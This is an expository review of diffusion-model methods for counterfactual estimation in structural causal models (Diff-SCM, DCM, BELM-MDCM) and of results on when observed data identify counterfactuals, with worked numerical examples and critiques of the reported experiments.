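ImageCFGen trains a separate encoder to recover the noise that corresponds to an image, and that encoder loses part of the image. A diffusion model doesn't need a separate encoder, because the same network can turn noise into an image and an image back into noise. Researchers have therefore used diffusion models as structural functions since 2022.

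### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε contains one standard normal number per pixel, and t is a step between 0 and T. The value α_t falls from about 1 at the start to nearly 0 at step T, where almost nothing of the image is left. When α_t = 0.64, for example, the image has weight 0.8 and the noise has weight 0.6.

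A neural network called the denoiser, ε_θ(x_t, t), estimates the noise ε from the noisy image x_t and the step number t. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it.

The original way of doing this adds some fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many images. A sampler from 2021 called DDIM leaves out the fresh noise. At each step it estimates the clean image,

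x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

and then mixes that estimate with the same estimated noise at the next lower noise level:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

The same starting noise now always gives the same image. DDIM inversion replaces t − 1 with t + 1 in the last formula to go from an image back to noise.

Abduction requires deterministic DDIM inversion, which maps each image to its own noise pattern. The sampler can then turn that pattern back into approximately the same image. Adding random noise instead would leave almost no information about the original image.

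Pearl's three steps are easy to implement if the denoiser also receives the attributes. Abduction converts the image to noise using its original attributes. Action replaces the attributes with their new values, or adds guidance towards them. Prediction converts the same noise back into an image.

### Diff-SCM: guidance from a classifier

Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, proposed Diff-SCM for a graph with two variables, in which an object's class causes its image. They describe adding noise to the variables in an SCM as gradually weakening the causal relations between them, until only independent Gaussian noise remains at step T. They treat this final noise as the exogenous noise.

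The denoiser in Diff-SCM does not receive the class. An *anti-causal predictor* supplies that information instead. This is a classifier that reads the class off a noisy image, so it predicts the cause from the effect. Abduction is DDIM inversion with the denoiser alone. On the way back, Diff-SCM corrects the noise estimate at every step to steer the image towards the new class c*:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(c* | x_t)

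The gradient ∇ log p(c* | x_t) gives the change to each pixel that would most increase the classifier's confidence in c*, and s sets the guidance strength.

Bayes' rule explains why this works. The prior probability of a class does not depend on the image, so

∇ log p(x_t | c) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(c | x_t)

A well-trained denoiser's output equals −√(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(x_t). With s = 1, the corrected estimate is therefore what a denoiser would output if it were also given the class.

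Sanchez and Tsaftaris tested Diff-SCM on MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs. They show only example images for ImageNet because the methods they compared against could not produce counterfactuals for it. On MNIST, they changed each test digit to a different, randomly chosen digit and compared the results with two earlier searches for counterfactual explanations. Diff-SCM's IM1 was 0.94, compared with 1.10 for the search guided by class prototypes and 1.05 for the one guided by the classifier's uncertainty.

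IM1 does not measure whether the result stays close to the original, so they added a measure of their own, counterfactual latent divergence (CLD). It uses a variational autoencoder to compute distances between images. For a 4 that becomes a 9, let a be the share of real 9s that are at least as close to the original as the counterfactual is. Let b be the share of real 4s that are at least as far from it. Then

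CLD = log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

A low a means the change was small compared with switching to another person's 9. A low b means the image is now further from the original than most 4s are. CLD lies between 0.69 and 1.69, and lower is better. Diff-SCM scored 1.08, and the two searches scored 1.25 and 1.19.

This comparison favours Diff-SCM somewhat, because Sanchez and Tsaftaris also used CLD to choose the guidance strength, s. They tried values from 0 to 3, and 0.7 was best. At 0 the method reconstructs the original, and at 3 it produces the requested digit but does not use the inferred noise. CLD also gives better scores to small changes, and a causal counterfactual may require a large one.

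Diff-SCM has a bigger limitation on graphs with more than two variables. Sanchez and Tsaftaris warn that if a third variable influences both the class and the image, the classifier will learn to rely on it, so the guidance will depend on it too. A moustache classifier trained on CelebA, for instance, may use a heavy jaw as evidence. Its gradient would then make a woman's face more masculine while adding the moustache, which is conditioning on the moustache rather than intervening on it. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) describes an extension of Diff-SCM that outlines lesions in medical images, but the experiments with Diff-SCM itself used only two variables.

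### DCM: one diffusion model per variable

*Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* (Chao, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2023) dropped the classifier and extended the idea to any known graph without hidden confounding. Its method, DCM, trains a separate diffusion model for every variable that has parents. Each denoiser is a small network that takes the parents' values as additional inputs.

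To compute a counterfactual, DCM works down the graph as ImageCFGen does. It encodes the observed value of each affected variable with the original parents and decodes the result with the parents' counterfactual values:

z = Enc(x, pa), x* = Dec(z, pa*)

Chao and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the denoiser's estimates with and without the parents, but it made the results worse. They explain that guidance makes the code z depend more on the parents, whereas exogenous noise should not depend on them at all. Image methods from 2025 and 2026 use other forms of guidance, and some add a learned semantic code to the abduction step.

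### What exact diffusion computes in one dimension

For a single number with a Gaussian distribution, the DCM counterfactual has a simple formula. Suppose that x, given its parents, is normal with mean m(pa) and standard deviation s(pa). It helps to rescale the noisy value and the noise level:

y = x_t / √α_t, τ = √((1 − α_t) / α_t)

Now y is simply the original value plus noise with standard deviation τ, and τ grows from 0 to a very large number. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *BELM*, a paper on samplers that invert exactly, use this form. With infinitely small steps, DDIM becomes

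dy = ε̂ dτ

No network is needed here, because the best estimate of the noise is an ordinary regression. The variance of y is s² + τ², and the noise accounts for τ² of it, so

ε̂ = τ · (y − m) / (s² + τ²)

Substituting this and dividing by y − m gives

dy / (y − m) = τ dτ / (s² + τ²)

The left side is the change in log(y − m), and the right side is the change in log √(s² + τ²). The two logarithms rise together, so the ratio

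(y − m) / √(s² + τ²)

stays constant along the whole path. At the start, where τ = 0, it equals (x − m(pa)) / s(pa). At the end, where τ is enormous, it equals the final noise value. Abduction therefore returns z = (x − m(pa)) / s(pa), and decoding with new parents gives

x* = m(pa*) + [s(pa*) / s(pa)] · (x − m(pa))

The digit with thickness 2 and intensity 25 has code z = 1, because the average intensity at that thickness is 20 and the standard deviation is 5. At thickness 3 the average is 30, so the counterfactual intensity is 35 if the standard deviation is still 5, as in the additive model. If thicker digits vary more and their standard deviation is 10, the counterfactual intensity is 40. This is the location-scale formula, which is not built into the diffusion model. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) proves the related result that, for normal distributions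 in any number of dimensions, the encoder is the optimal transport map to the standard normal, which is the map that moves the data the least overall.

Other distributions have no such formula, but in one dimension the paths still cannot cross, because the denoiser determines a single path through each point. A case that starts above another also ends above it, so the encoder preserves rank. The counterfactual therefore has the same percentile among cases with the new parents as the observed value had among cases with the old ones. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) describes the same rule, using quantile regression instead of diffusion. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that two models can infer different noise values for a case and still produce the same counterfactual if they give the case the same rank.

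Exact diffusion thus drops the assumption that noise is additive but still assumes that interventions preserve rank, which may be false. Suppose half of all patients have a blood pressure near 150 without a drug and near 120 with it, while the other half have pressures near 140 without it and near 130 with it, so the drug reverses the order of the two halves. A diffusion model that fits the treated and untreated groups perfectly would match the higher untreated values with the higher treated values, and predict 130 for a patient who would really have had 120. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) lists rank preservation among the assumptions that researchers use to infer unobserved outcomes, and notes that its usual form applies only to continuous outcomes.

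Ranks also show a flaw in Diff-SCM's abduction, which doesn't use the original class. For example, each image might be a single number from one of two equally common classes, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 0 is exactly average for its class, but an encoder that isn't given the class places it at the 25th percentile of all cases. Decoding towards the other class with s = 1 then gives that class's 25th percentile, about 9.3, instead of 10. Even decoding towards the original class would give −0.7 instead of 0. Both errors occur even with perfect networks and infinitely small steps. DCM avoids them because its encoder receives the original parents.

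### DCM's error bound

Chao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a counterfactual is at least as accurate as the model's reconstructions. For a single continuous variable whose noise is independent of its parents, they require that

- the code z is independent of the parents,
- the true structural function is smooth and strictly increasing in the noise, and
- the encoder is smooth and invertible for each value of the parents.

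They show that z is then a relabelling of the true noise: z = q(u), where q is invertible and the same for all parents. Most of the bound follows from this. The observed value x and the true counterfactual x* come from the same u, so they have the same code:

Enc(x, pa) = q(u) = Enc(x*, pa*)

Decoding this code with the new parents gives the model's counterfactual, which is also its reconstruction of x*, because x* has the same code. So if the model's reconstruction error never exceeds some bound, the counterfactual's error doesn't exceed it either.

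The proof also assumes that the encoder is either increasing for all parent values or decreasing for all of them. Without this, a model could use z for some parents and −z for others, like the generator that made wide faces narrow when it added a moustache. The exact diffusion encoder satisfies this condition because its paths cannot cross. The bound also requires small reconstruction errors at x* with the new parents, a combination nobody has observed. Errors measured on the dataset are a poor substitute if the intervention creates unusual combinations.

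Chao and colleagues tested whether the codes were independent of X₁ by fitting DCM 100 times to X₂ = X₁² + U. The p-values averaged 0.196, and a tenth fell below 0.004, whereas under independence they would average 0.5, and a tenth would fall below 0.1. Chao and colleagues consider this compatible with nearly independent codes, but it suggests that the codes often retain some information about the parents, even for an easy additive equation. This may be partly because noising stops too early. With their settings, √α_T is about 0.075, so the final noise still contains the original value with a weight of about 7.5%.

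### Results on additive and non-additive equations

Chao and colleagues compared DCM with three other methods on simulated data. Additive regression uses the best of several standard regression models, CAREFL is a normalising flow that uses only the causal order of the variables, and VACA is an autoencoder built on the causal graph. They trained every method on 5,000 cases. The table gives the mean squared error of the counterfactuals for some of the simulations, averaged over 20 runs for the ten-variable graphs and 10 runs for the small ones.

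| Graph and equations | DCM | Additive regression | CAREFL | VACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (10 variables), additive | 0.034 | 0.107 | 0.175 | 0.410 |
| Ladder (10 variables), non-additive | 0.043 | 0.107 | 0.223 | 0.274 |
| Random (10 variables), additive | 0.095 | 0.237 | 0.526 | 0.821 |
| Random (10 variables), non-additive | 0.201 | 0.448 | 0.543 | 1.248 |
| Triangle (3 variables), non-additive | 0.263 | 0.973 | 1.220 | 1.737 |
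| Chain (3 variables), additive | 0.003 | 0.024 | 0.196 | 0.260 |
| Chain (3 variables), non-additive | 0.758 | 0.886 | 1.058 | 0.988 |

DCM had the lowest counterfactual error in every simulation, including those with additive noise, where additive regression makes the right assumption. Chao and colleagues suggest that standard regression models had trouble fitting the true equations, which were small neural networks in the larger graphs. Results on the random non-additive graphs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.575 for DCM, so the average for those graphs is imprecise.

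The last row is the most informative. Chao and colleagues scaled the variables to a variance of about 1, so an error of 0.758 is not much better than guessing the average. Yet DCM fitted the observed data from this graph about as well as it fitted the others. The trouble lies in one of the equations, given here before scaling:

X₂ = 1 / ((U + X₁)² + 0.5)

Suppose a case has X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 0.67. Its noise U is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If X₁ had been 1, X₂ would have been either 0.22 or 2, depending on U. No method could have done well here, because the data cannot be used to determine which value is right. The equation violates the condition that the structural function increases with the noise, and a small reconstruction error would not reveal this violation.

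Chao and colleagues also used DCM to estimate the average effect of childcare on infants' test scores in a standard benchmark dataset. Its individual counterfactuals gave an average effect of 4.013, close to the correct value of 4.021. The researchers take this as a sign that the individual counterfactuals were accurate too, but the evidence is weak because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

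### Why DDIM inversion is inexact

The Gaussian formula assumes infinitely small steps, but real samplers take perhaps 50 to 1,000 steps, so DDIM inversion fails to retrace the sampler's path. To move from step t to t − 1, the sampler uses the noise estimate at x_t. To reverse that step, the inversion would need the same estimate, but it has not yet computed x_t, so it uses the estimate at x_{t−1} instead.

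The Gaussian case shows the size of the effect. With m = 0 and s = 1, the noise estimate is ε̂ = τy / (1 + τ²). At y = 1 and τ = 1, the estimate is 0.5, so one step up to τ = 2 gives y = 1.5. The estimate there is 2 × 1.5 / 5 = 0.6, so the step back down gives 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 instead of the original 1. Two half-sized steps each way return 0.947. In general, halving the step size roughly halves the total error.

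Wang and colleagues removed the mismatch with a formula that connects three neighbouring states through the noise estimate at the middle one:

y_{i−1} = a · y_{i+1} + b · y_i + c · ε̂(y_i)

One can solve this for either outer state, using the same noise estimate in both directions. In the example, y = 1 at τ = 1 and y = 1.25 at τ = 1.5, where the estimate is 0.577. Stepping across the middle state gives 1 + 0.577 = 1.577 at τ = 2, close to the exact value of 1.581. Stepping back gives 1.577 − 0.577, which is exactly 1. However, each step needs two known states, so the code has to include the last two states of the path.

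### BELM-MDCM

Wu, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Causal Round Trip*, applied this idea to causal models. They argue that inexact inversion corrupts the inferred noise and limits the accuracy of counterfactuals, no matter how much data is available. Their method, BELM-MDCM, replaces DDIM with a sampler based on the work of Wang and colleagues. It uses diffusion models only for the most important variables, such as a treatment and its outcome, and simpler models for the rest. It adds a second term to the training loss that rewards accurate prediction of a variable from its parents.

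The sampler in their paper may not be exactly invertible. The published update combines the noise estimates at two neighbouring states, including one at an end of the three-state formula. Wang and colleagues exclude estimates at the end states, because computing the estimate at a state requires already knowing that state.

The experiments use tables of numbers, not images. In the main comparison, the people and their characteristics came from a real study of job training, but Wu and colleagues simulated the earnings so that they knew the true effect of training on each person. The effect averaged between about $2,100 and $2,500 at the four education levels they report. The table shows the typical error in the estimated effect for one person (the root mean squared error).

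| Method | Inversion | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| BELM-MDCM | exact, according to the paper | 1,072 |
| Additive noise, random forest | exact | 1,533 |
| Same diffusion method with DDIM | approximate | 2,086 |
| Normalising flow | exact | 442,230 |

Replacing DDIM halved the error, which supports the claim that inversion matters. However, the normalising flow also inverts exactly, and its estimates were useless. Wu and colleagues argue that many invertible functions fit the same data and that the flow learned a wrong one. That explanation doesn't suit this simulation, where the outcome is a single number with additive noise, so any increasing function that fitted the earnings of both trained and untrained people would have given the right counterfactuals. More likely, the flow had a good overall training loss but fitted badly for the kinds of people who rarely appear in the data with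 the other treatment.

In another comparison on simulated earnings of this kind, BELM-MDCM had an error of 538, compared with 564 for a causal forest. A causal forest estimates effects by comparing similar people, without inferring each person's noise. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so perfect abduction brought no clear benefit there.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method recovered the true noise:

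score = exp(−(noise error + reconstruction error))

The noise error is the mean squared difference between the inferred and true noise, divided by the mean square of the true noise. BELM-MDCM had the highest score in every run, 0.3679, which its paper presents as proof that the model conserves causal information. But 0.3679 is e⁻¹, and the paper sets the model's reconstruction error to zero by definition, so its noise error was 1, the same as if it had inferred zero noise for every individual.

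Another test used an equation that has no inverse, Y = 5T + 2W + U². The typical error was 0.77 with the new sampler and 1.38 with DDIM, although DDIM matched the overall distribution slightly better. This test is easier than it appears because the lost sign of U never affects Y, so U² acts as ordinary additive noise. In the chain graph where DCM failed, the sign does change the counterfactual.

### Exact reconstruction and correct counterfactuals

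A model can reconstruct every input perfectly and still produce wrong counterfactuals. If the encoder copies its input (z = x) and the decoder copies z, reconstruction is exact, but intervening on the parents of x never changes the output.

Wu and colleagues' own error bound separates the two issues:

expected squared error ≤ 2 · (reconstruction error) + 2L² · (code mismatch)

Here L measures how strongly the decoder amplifies differences between codes. The code mismatch is the squared distance between the code of the observed case and the code of its true counterfactual. Exact inversion eliminates only the reconstruction error. For the copying model, all of the error is code mismatch.

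Their experiments suggest that the mismatch is often the larger problem. On a simulated dataset with a true average effect of 202, the full method had an error of 12.1. Going back to DDIM raised the error to 17.7, but removing the extra term from the training loss raised it to 64.5. These are errors in the average effect, so the errors for individuals may be larger.

Requiring the code to be independent of the parents rules out the copying model. For one continuous variable, a perfect fit and an increasing encoder then give the rank-preserving counterfactual, which is correct if the true mechanism preserves rank. An image has thousands of pixels and no single ranking. If its code is standard normal, a model could rotate the code for some attribute values and not others. Like the switch from z to −z, this would change the counterfactuals without affecting the fit to the data or the reconstructions.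 Chao and colleagues extend their bound to three or more dimensions by assuming that the relation between the true noise and the code can only rotate and uniformly rescale small regions. They call this assumption "highly restrictive" and hard to verify.

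## Why observed data do not settle a counterfactual, 2023–2024

Nobody observes the exogenous noise of a case, so two causal models with the same graph can fit the data equally well and still infer different noise for the same photograph. Whether their counterfactuals also differ depends on the modeller's assumptions.

The assumptions define a class of allowed SCMs. A counterfactual question Q is identifiable if, for every two models M₁ and M₂ in that class,

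P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

Let P(M) be the distribution of the observed variables under model M, and let Q(M) be the answer to a counterfactual question under M. Counterfactual identifiability means that, for every such question, all allowed models with the same P(M) have the same Q(M).

Identifiability is defined by comparing whole distributions, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot help with a question that is not identifiable. Two models that fit the observed distribution but give different answers are enough to show that a question is not identifiable. Even if every allowed model that fits gives the same answer, that answer can be wrong, because the true model may lie outside the allowed class.

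### Three mechanisms with the same data

An example in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* needs only one structural function. The parent PA is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of PA. The table shows three possible mechanisms for X, each applied to a case with PA = 0 and X = 0.8.

| Mechanism | X when PA = 0 | X when PA = 1 | Inferred U | X if PA had been 1 |
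|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: PA + U | U | 1 + U | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| B: PA + 1 − U | 1 − U | 2 − U | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| C: U or 2 − U | U | 2 − U | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Under all three mechanisms, X is uniform between 0 and 1 when PA = 0 and uniform between 1 and 2 when PA = 1, so all three fit any dataset equally well. The noise value inferred for the case differs between A and B, but their counterfactuals agree because both keep the case at the 80th percentile of its group. C gives a different counterfactual because it moves the case from the 80th percentile to the 20th.

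A classifier that labels X positive above 1.5 labels this case negative. Under A or B, the label would have been positive if PA had been 1, so PA explains the negative label. Under C, the label would have been negative either way. For a case with X = 0.2, A gives 1.2 and the label stays negative, while C gives 1.8 and the label becomes positive. A and C give opposite explanations for every case with PA = 0, except one at exactly X = 0.5, even though the classifier is fully known and both mechanisms fit the data perfectly.

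### Averages and individual explanations

A and C still give the same result for the group, with half of the cases with PA = 0 becoming positive if PA were 1, and differ only in which cases make up that half.

In this example even the number of changed labels is the same, but that is a coincidence of the classifier. Another classifier might receive both X and PA and label a case positive if X is in the upper half of its group (X > PA + 0.5). Changing PA then changes no labels under A, because every case stays in its half, but changes every label under C, because every case moves to the other half. On the same data, this classifier therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to PA under A and violates it for everyone under C.

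The bias score that Dash and colleagues used with ImageCFGen is zero under both mechanisms, because it equals the change in the share of positive labels:

bias = P(y_c = 1) − P(y_r = 1)

Here y_r is the label of a reconstruction and y_c is the label of its counterfactual. Each term on the right depends on only one set of images. Shuffling the counterfactuals among the original photographs would leave both terms unchanged, so the score does not depend on which counterfactual belongs to which photograph.

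The share of changed labels depends on how the generator pairs images, as well as on how the classifier behaves. In the audit of the attractiveness classifier, black hair had a bias of 0.018 and changed 10.3% of the labels. If half of the reconstructions had the label "attractive", the two averages alone would allow any share from 1.8% to 98.2%. Keeping the other attributes fixed narrows that range but does not generally reduce it to one number.

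In a Markovian SCM with the right graph, the data determine the averages, provided that they contain all the necessary combinations of attributes. For photographs that lack an attribute A, the share that would get the label if they had it is

Σ P(parents = p | A = 0) · P(Y = 1 | A = 1, parents = p)

where Y is the classifier's label and the sum runs over the possible values p of A's parents. An auditor can estimate every term by running the classifier on real photographs, which gives a check on the generator's average. No such check exists for a single photograph.

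Hidden confounding can also make the average wrong. ImageCFGen's main model of faces has no gender attribute, so gender must be part of the image noise, which the model treats as independent of skin colour. Suppose women are more common among photographs labelled pale than among the others. A generator that fits this data perfectly must then turn some men into women when it makes skin paler, because otherwise too few of its pale faces would be women. The bias score for pale skin would then include the classifier's response to gender.

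### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa and colleagues published a general version of this limit in 2022, the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem concerns Pearl's three levels of questions: association, intervention and counterfactual. For almost all SCMs, complete knowledge of the lower levels is not enough to answer some questions at the next level without further assumptions.

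Experiments are therefore not enough to settle counterfactuals. In the three-mechanism example, a coin flip independent of U determines PA, so the data are equivalent to those from a perfect randomised experiment. A, B and C give the same predictions for every intervention, but C gives a different counterfactual for the observed case than A and B do. In general, a known graph without hidden confounding is enough to infer the effects of interventions from observed associations, but not to infer counterfactuals.

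Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, illustrate the second gap with a casino that has three slot machines. Each day the casino gives one machine a 60% chance of winning, another 40% and the last 20%. It predicts from a customer's mood which machine the customer will choose, and gives that machine the 40% chance. Customers then win 40% of the time at every machine. They would also win 40% of the time if an experimenter assigned the machines at random, because the 60% and 20% chances average to 40%.

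In the rigged casino, customers who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time at machine 0, and customers who chose machine 1 would have won 20% of the time at machine 0. In a casino that ignored mood, both figures would be 40%. The two casinos produce the same observations and the same experimental averages, but differ in what would have happened to people who chose a particular machine if they had chosen another. The graph "choice → win" rules out the rigged casino, because mood affects both the choice and the payout in that casino. Choosing a graph therefore involves assumptions about counterfactuals that even an experiment may not test.

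### Mechanisms that can be inverted

Researchers can restrict the causal graph, the equations or both. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) divides earlier results into those that restrict the graph to identify particular counterfactual effects and those that restrict the equations to identify the outcomes themselves.

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, combined a known graph with bijective mechanisms, which one can invert to recover the noise exactly. They proved that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals if and only if the noise values they infer are related by

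u₁ = g(u₂)

where g is invertible and is the same for all values of the parents. A and B meet this condition with g(u) = 1 − u. For A and C, g has to be u when PA = 0 and 1 − u when PA = 1, so their counterfactuals differ even though both mechanisms are bijective.

The theorems of Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give extra conditions for three causal structures.

**No hidden confounding.** If U is independent of the parents and X is a single number, it suffices that the mechanism is strictly increasing in U for all values of the parents, or strictly decreasing for all of them. C fails because it increases when PA = 0 and decreases when PA = 1. For continuous variables, the counterfactual is

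x* = F⁻¹(F(x | pa) | pa*)

where F(x | pa) is the share of cases with parents pa whose value is at most x. This is the rank-preserving rule that an exact diffusion model also follows in one dimension. The right side contains only observable distributions, so every allowed model must give the same answer. The result covers additive noise on a single variable as a special case.

An instrumental variable affects X only through X's parents and is independent of the noise U. With a suitable instrument, the data determine the counterfactual even if U and the parents share hidden causes. The theorem requires X to be a single number and its mechanism to be smooth and monotone in U. The parents and the instrument must take the same finite number of values, and the instrument must influence the parents strongly enough at every value of U. If each takes two values, switching the instrument must change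 the probability that the parents take a given value by at least some fixed amount, whatever U is.

In this case, an observed common cause, Z, accounts for all the dependence between U and the parents. The theorem requires the distribution of U to vary enough with Z, but it does not require monotonicity. It also covers X and U with several dimensions.

Z can take the place of monotonicity, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose high values of U are more common when Z = 1 and low values are more common when Z = 0. Among cases with PA = 1, mechanism A then produces mostly values near 2 when Z = 1, while C produces mostly values near 1, so the data can now distinguish them. But for noise with d dimensions, the theorem requires at least d + 1 different values of Z, each shifting the noise differently, so a 28 × 28 digit with one noise value per pixel would need 785.

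Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested all three structures on simulated video streaming, where the true counterfactuals are known. A player chooses a bitrate for each few seconds of video, and the counterfactual is the download speed it would have achieved at another bitrate. The noise is the capacity of the network link. Monotonicity is physically justified here because more capacity gives a higher speed at any bitrate.

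The standard simulator assumes that the bitrate does not affect the speed. The learned model's mean squared error was 4.1% of that simulator's when bitrates were chosen at random, which removes the confounding. It was 10.0% when the instrument was random assignment to one of ten bitrate-choosing programs. It was 10.4% when the program chose bitrates based on the amount of video already downloaded, a recorded common cause, though this figure varied a lot between runs.

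The image noise of a face has no comparable ordering. Even for a single number, the data cannot confirm that the mechanism is monotonic. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* compares monotonicity to an assumption in epidemiology that there are no "defiers", people whose risk of disease would fall if they were exposed to a risk factor. If the true mechanism were C, a modeller who allowed only increasing mechanisms would get a unique but wrong answer of 1.8.

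### Rotated noise

The number of possible disagreements grows when there are several noise dimensions. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, applied this warning to methods such as DeepSCM, ImageCFGen and Diff-SCM. They assumed the most favourable conditions: a known graph, no hidden confounding, unlimited data and perfect training.

Their proof starts from the true mechanism f, with standard normal noise u in two dimensions. They divide the possible parent values into two sets, S₁ and S₂, and define another mechanism:

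f′(u, pa) = f(u, pa) if pa is in S₁

f′(u, pa) = f(R(u), pa) if pa is in S₂

where R is a rotation. A cloud of standard normal points looks the same after any rotation, so f′ produces exactly the same data as f. But for a case observed with parents in S₁ and changed to parents in S₂, f′ rotates the noise and gives a different counterfactual. The only exception is a mechanism that rotation does not affect, which would not need two-dimensional noise in the first place.

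For example, suppose one noise value sets face width and the other sets nose length, both in standard deviations from the average. A clean-shaven person has noise (1, 0), meaning a wide face and an average nose. The true counterfactual with a beard keeps both features. A model that rotates the noise by 90 degrees for bearded faces would show a face of average width with a long nose, (0, 1). Rotating by an angle θ gives (cos θ, sin θ), so the possible answers form a continuous range. Rotations of the 16-number code in DeepSCM's digit model have 120 independent angles.

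Requiring an invertible mechanism does not settle the counterfactual, because rotations are invertible. Assuming additive noise excludes rotations, since the noise must then enter in the same way for all parents, but additive noise describes pixels poorly. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to extend monotonicity to several dimensions. Later work on optimal transport addresses this problem.

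### Searching for a model that disagrees

A user may not need exact identifiability. *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables* (2022) defines identifiability with a tolerance, requiring that the estimated counterfactual distribution end up within a distance δ of the true one given unlimited data. The practical question is then how far apart two well-fitting models can be.

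Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman proposed a direct test of whether observed data settle a counterfactual. They train one model in the usual way, then train a second to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals that differ as much as possible from the first model's. A large difference shows that fitting the data does not determine the counterfactual. The user can then add assumptions to both models and repeat the test.

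They tried it on the Morpho-MNIST equation that computes intensity from thickness, using the same normalising flow as Pawlowski and colleagues. The second model fit the data worse as soon as they rewarded it for disagreeing with the first, as expected for a monotone mechanism with one-dimensional noise. This result depends on the chosen flow, whose form already excludes most alternatives.

Their other test used GANs to learn a mechanism with two-dimensional noise and a two-dimensional output. The second model could disagree substantially before its fit deteriorated. They scaled the errors so that predicting no change would have a mean squared error of about 1, and the disagreement also reached about 1. In the worst case, a well-fitting model could therefore be as inaccurate as assuming that the intervention has no effect.

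Xia and colleagues developed a related search for a single counterfactual probability, such as the probability that a treated patient would have recovered without treatment. Their neural causal models are SCMs whose structural functions are neural networks and whose noise is uniform between 0 and 1. Variables with hidden common causes share noise terms, so the model need not be Markovian. The method can also combine observational and experimental data.

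They proved that every neural causal model built on a graph obeys the graph's counterfactual constraints, and that for every SCM with that graph, some neural causal model agrees with it on all three levels of questions. A probability is therefore identifiable among neural causal models exactly when it is identifiable among all SCMs with the same graph.

The algorithm trains two models to match the available data, one making the counterfactual probability as low as possible and the other making it as high as possible. If the two results are equal, the algorithm returns that number. Otherwise, it reports failure. For variables with finitely many values, its answer is always correct given unlimited data and perfect training.

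In practice, the two results are never exactly equal, so the researchers compared them with a statistical test. They ran 32 experiments, combining four graphs, four kinds of question and two sets of available data. The GAN-based version was more accurate on average than the maximum-likelihood version, which tended to classify unidentifiable questions as identifiable. For identifiable questions, the GAN version's error was consistently below 0.05 with enough data. All variables were binary except one, which had up to 16 binary components, so the data had far fewer dimensions than images do.

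In both searches, finding two models that disagree is strong evidence against identifiability, but failing to find them may only mean that training got stuck.

### Why a causal graph does not settle an image edit

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, applied this theory to photographs. Their models divide the generative process as usual into attributes and an image mechanism, but allow hidden confounding among the attributes and between the attributes and the image noise. They assume that the attributes have finitely many values and can be read off the image without error.

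Two impossibility results show that images and their labels alone almost never determine the distribution of counterfactual images, and that adding the correct causal graph still does not determine it.

The attributes in the running example are gender, age (young or old) and grey hair. In the data, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. The question is whether a young man without grey hair would have grey hair if he were old.

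Suppose a hidden cause of age determines hair colour, and ageing itself has no effect on it. This model can match the data exactly, but in it the man never turns grey. In the model that Pan and Bareinboim treat as true, age does affect hair, and he turns grey with probability 0.4. The graph requires an arrow from age to hair, so it rules out the model with the hidden cause.

It does not rule out every alternative. In the true model, independent noise terms determine whether someone has grey hair when young and when old, so the man's present hair is not evidence of what it would be in old age. In another model with the same graph, everyone who has grey hair when young would also have it when old. This model matches the data only if a quarter of the others turn grey, so the man's probability of grey hair in old age is 0.25.

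Among 100 young men, 20 have grey hair, and 40 would have it if all of them were old. If the 20 kept their grey hair, 20 of the other 80 would turn grey, or 25%. If all 20 lost it, 40 of the 80 would turn grey, or 50%. The data and the graph allow any value from 25% to 50%. The Gumbel procedure that Pawlowski and colleagues proposed for categorical variables would give 25%, because under it people keep an outcome that becomes more likely.

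Features without labels cause a separate problem. Suppose half of the people at each age are smiling. In one model, a coin flip determines whether a person smiles, and age has no effect. In another, changing someone's age reverses the result of the flip. Half of the people at each age still smile, so the data are the same. But when the models age an unsmiling young man in a photograph, the first leaves him unsmiling and the second makes him smile. With the second model, an emotion classifier would seem to respond to age even if it responds only to smiles.

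### A guarantee within bounds

Pan and Bareinboim address this problem with a weaker requirement. The user selects a *care set*, the labelled attributes whose counterfactual behaviour matters. A model is *counterfactually consistent* for this set if it matches the observed data and its counterfactual probabilities for these attributes lie within the range that the data and graph allow.

Any model that has the right graph and fits the data perfectly meets this standard almost by definition, because the range contains the answers of all such models. The standard is still useful for excluding bad edits. In the example, age does not affect gender, so an aged man must remain a man with probability 1. He must turn grey with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5, so an editor that always leaves hair unchanged fails.

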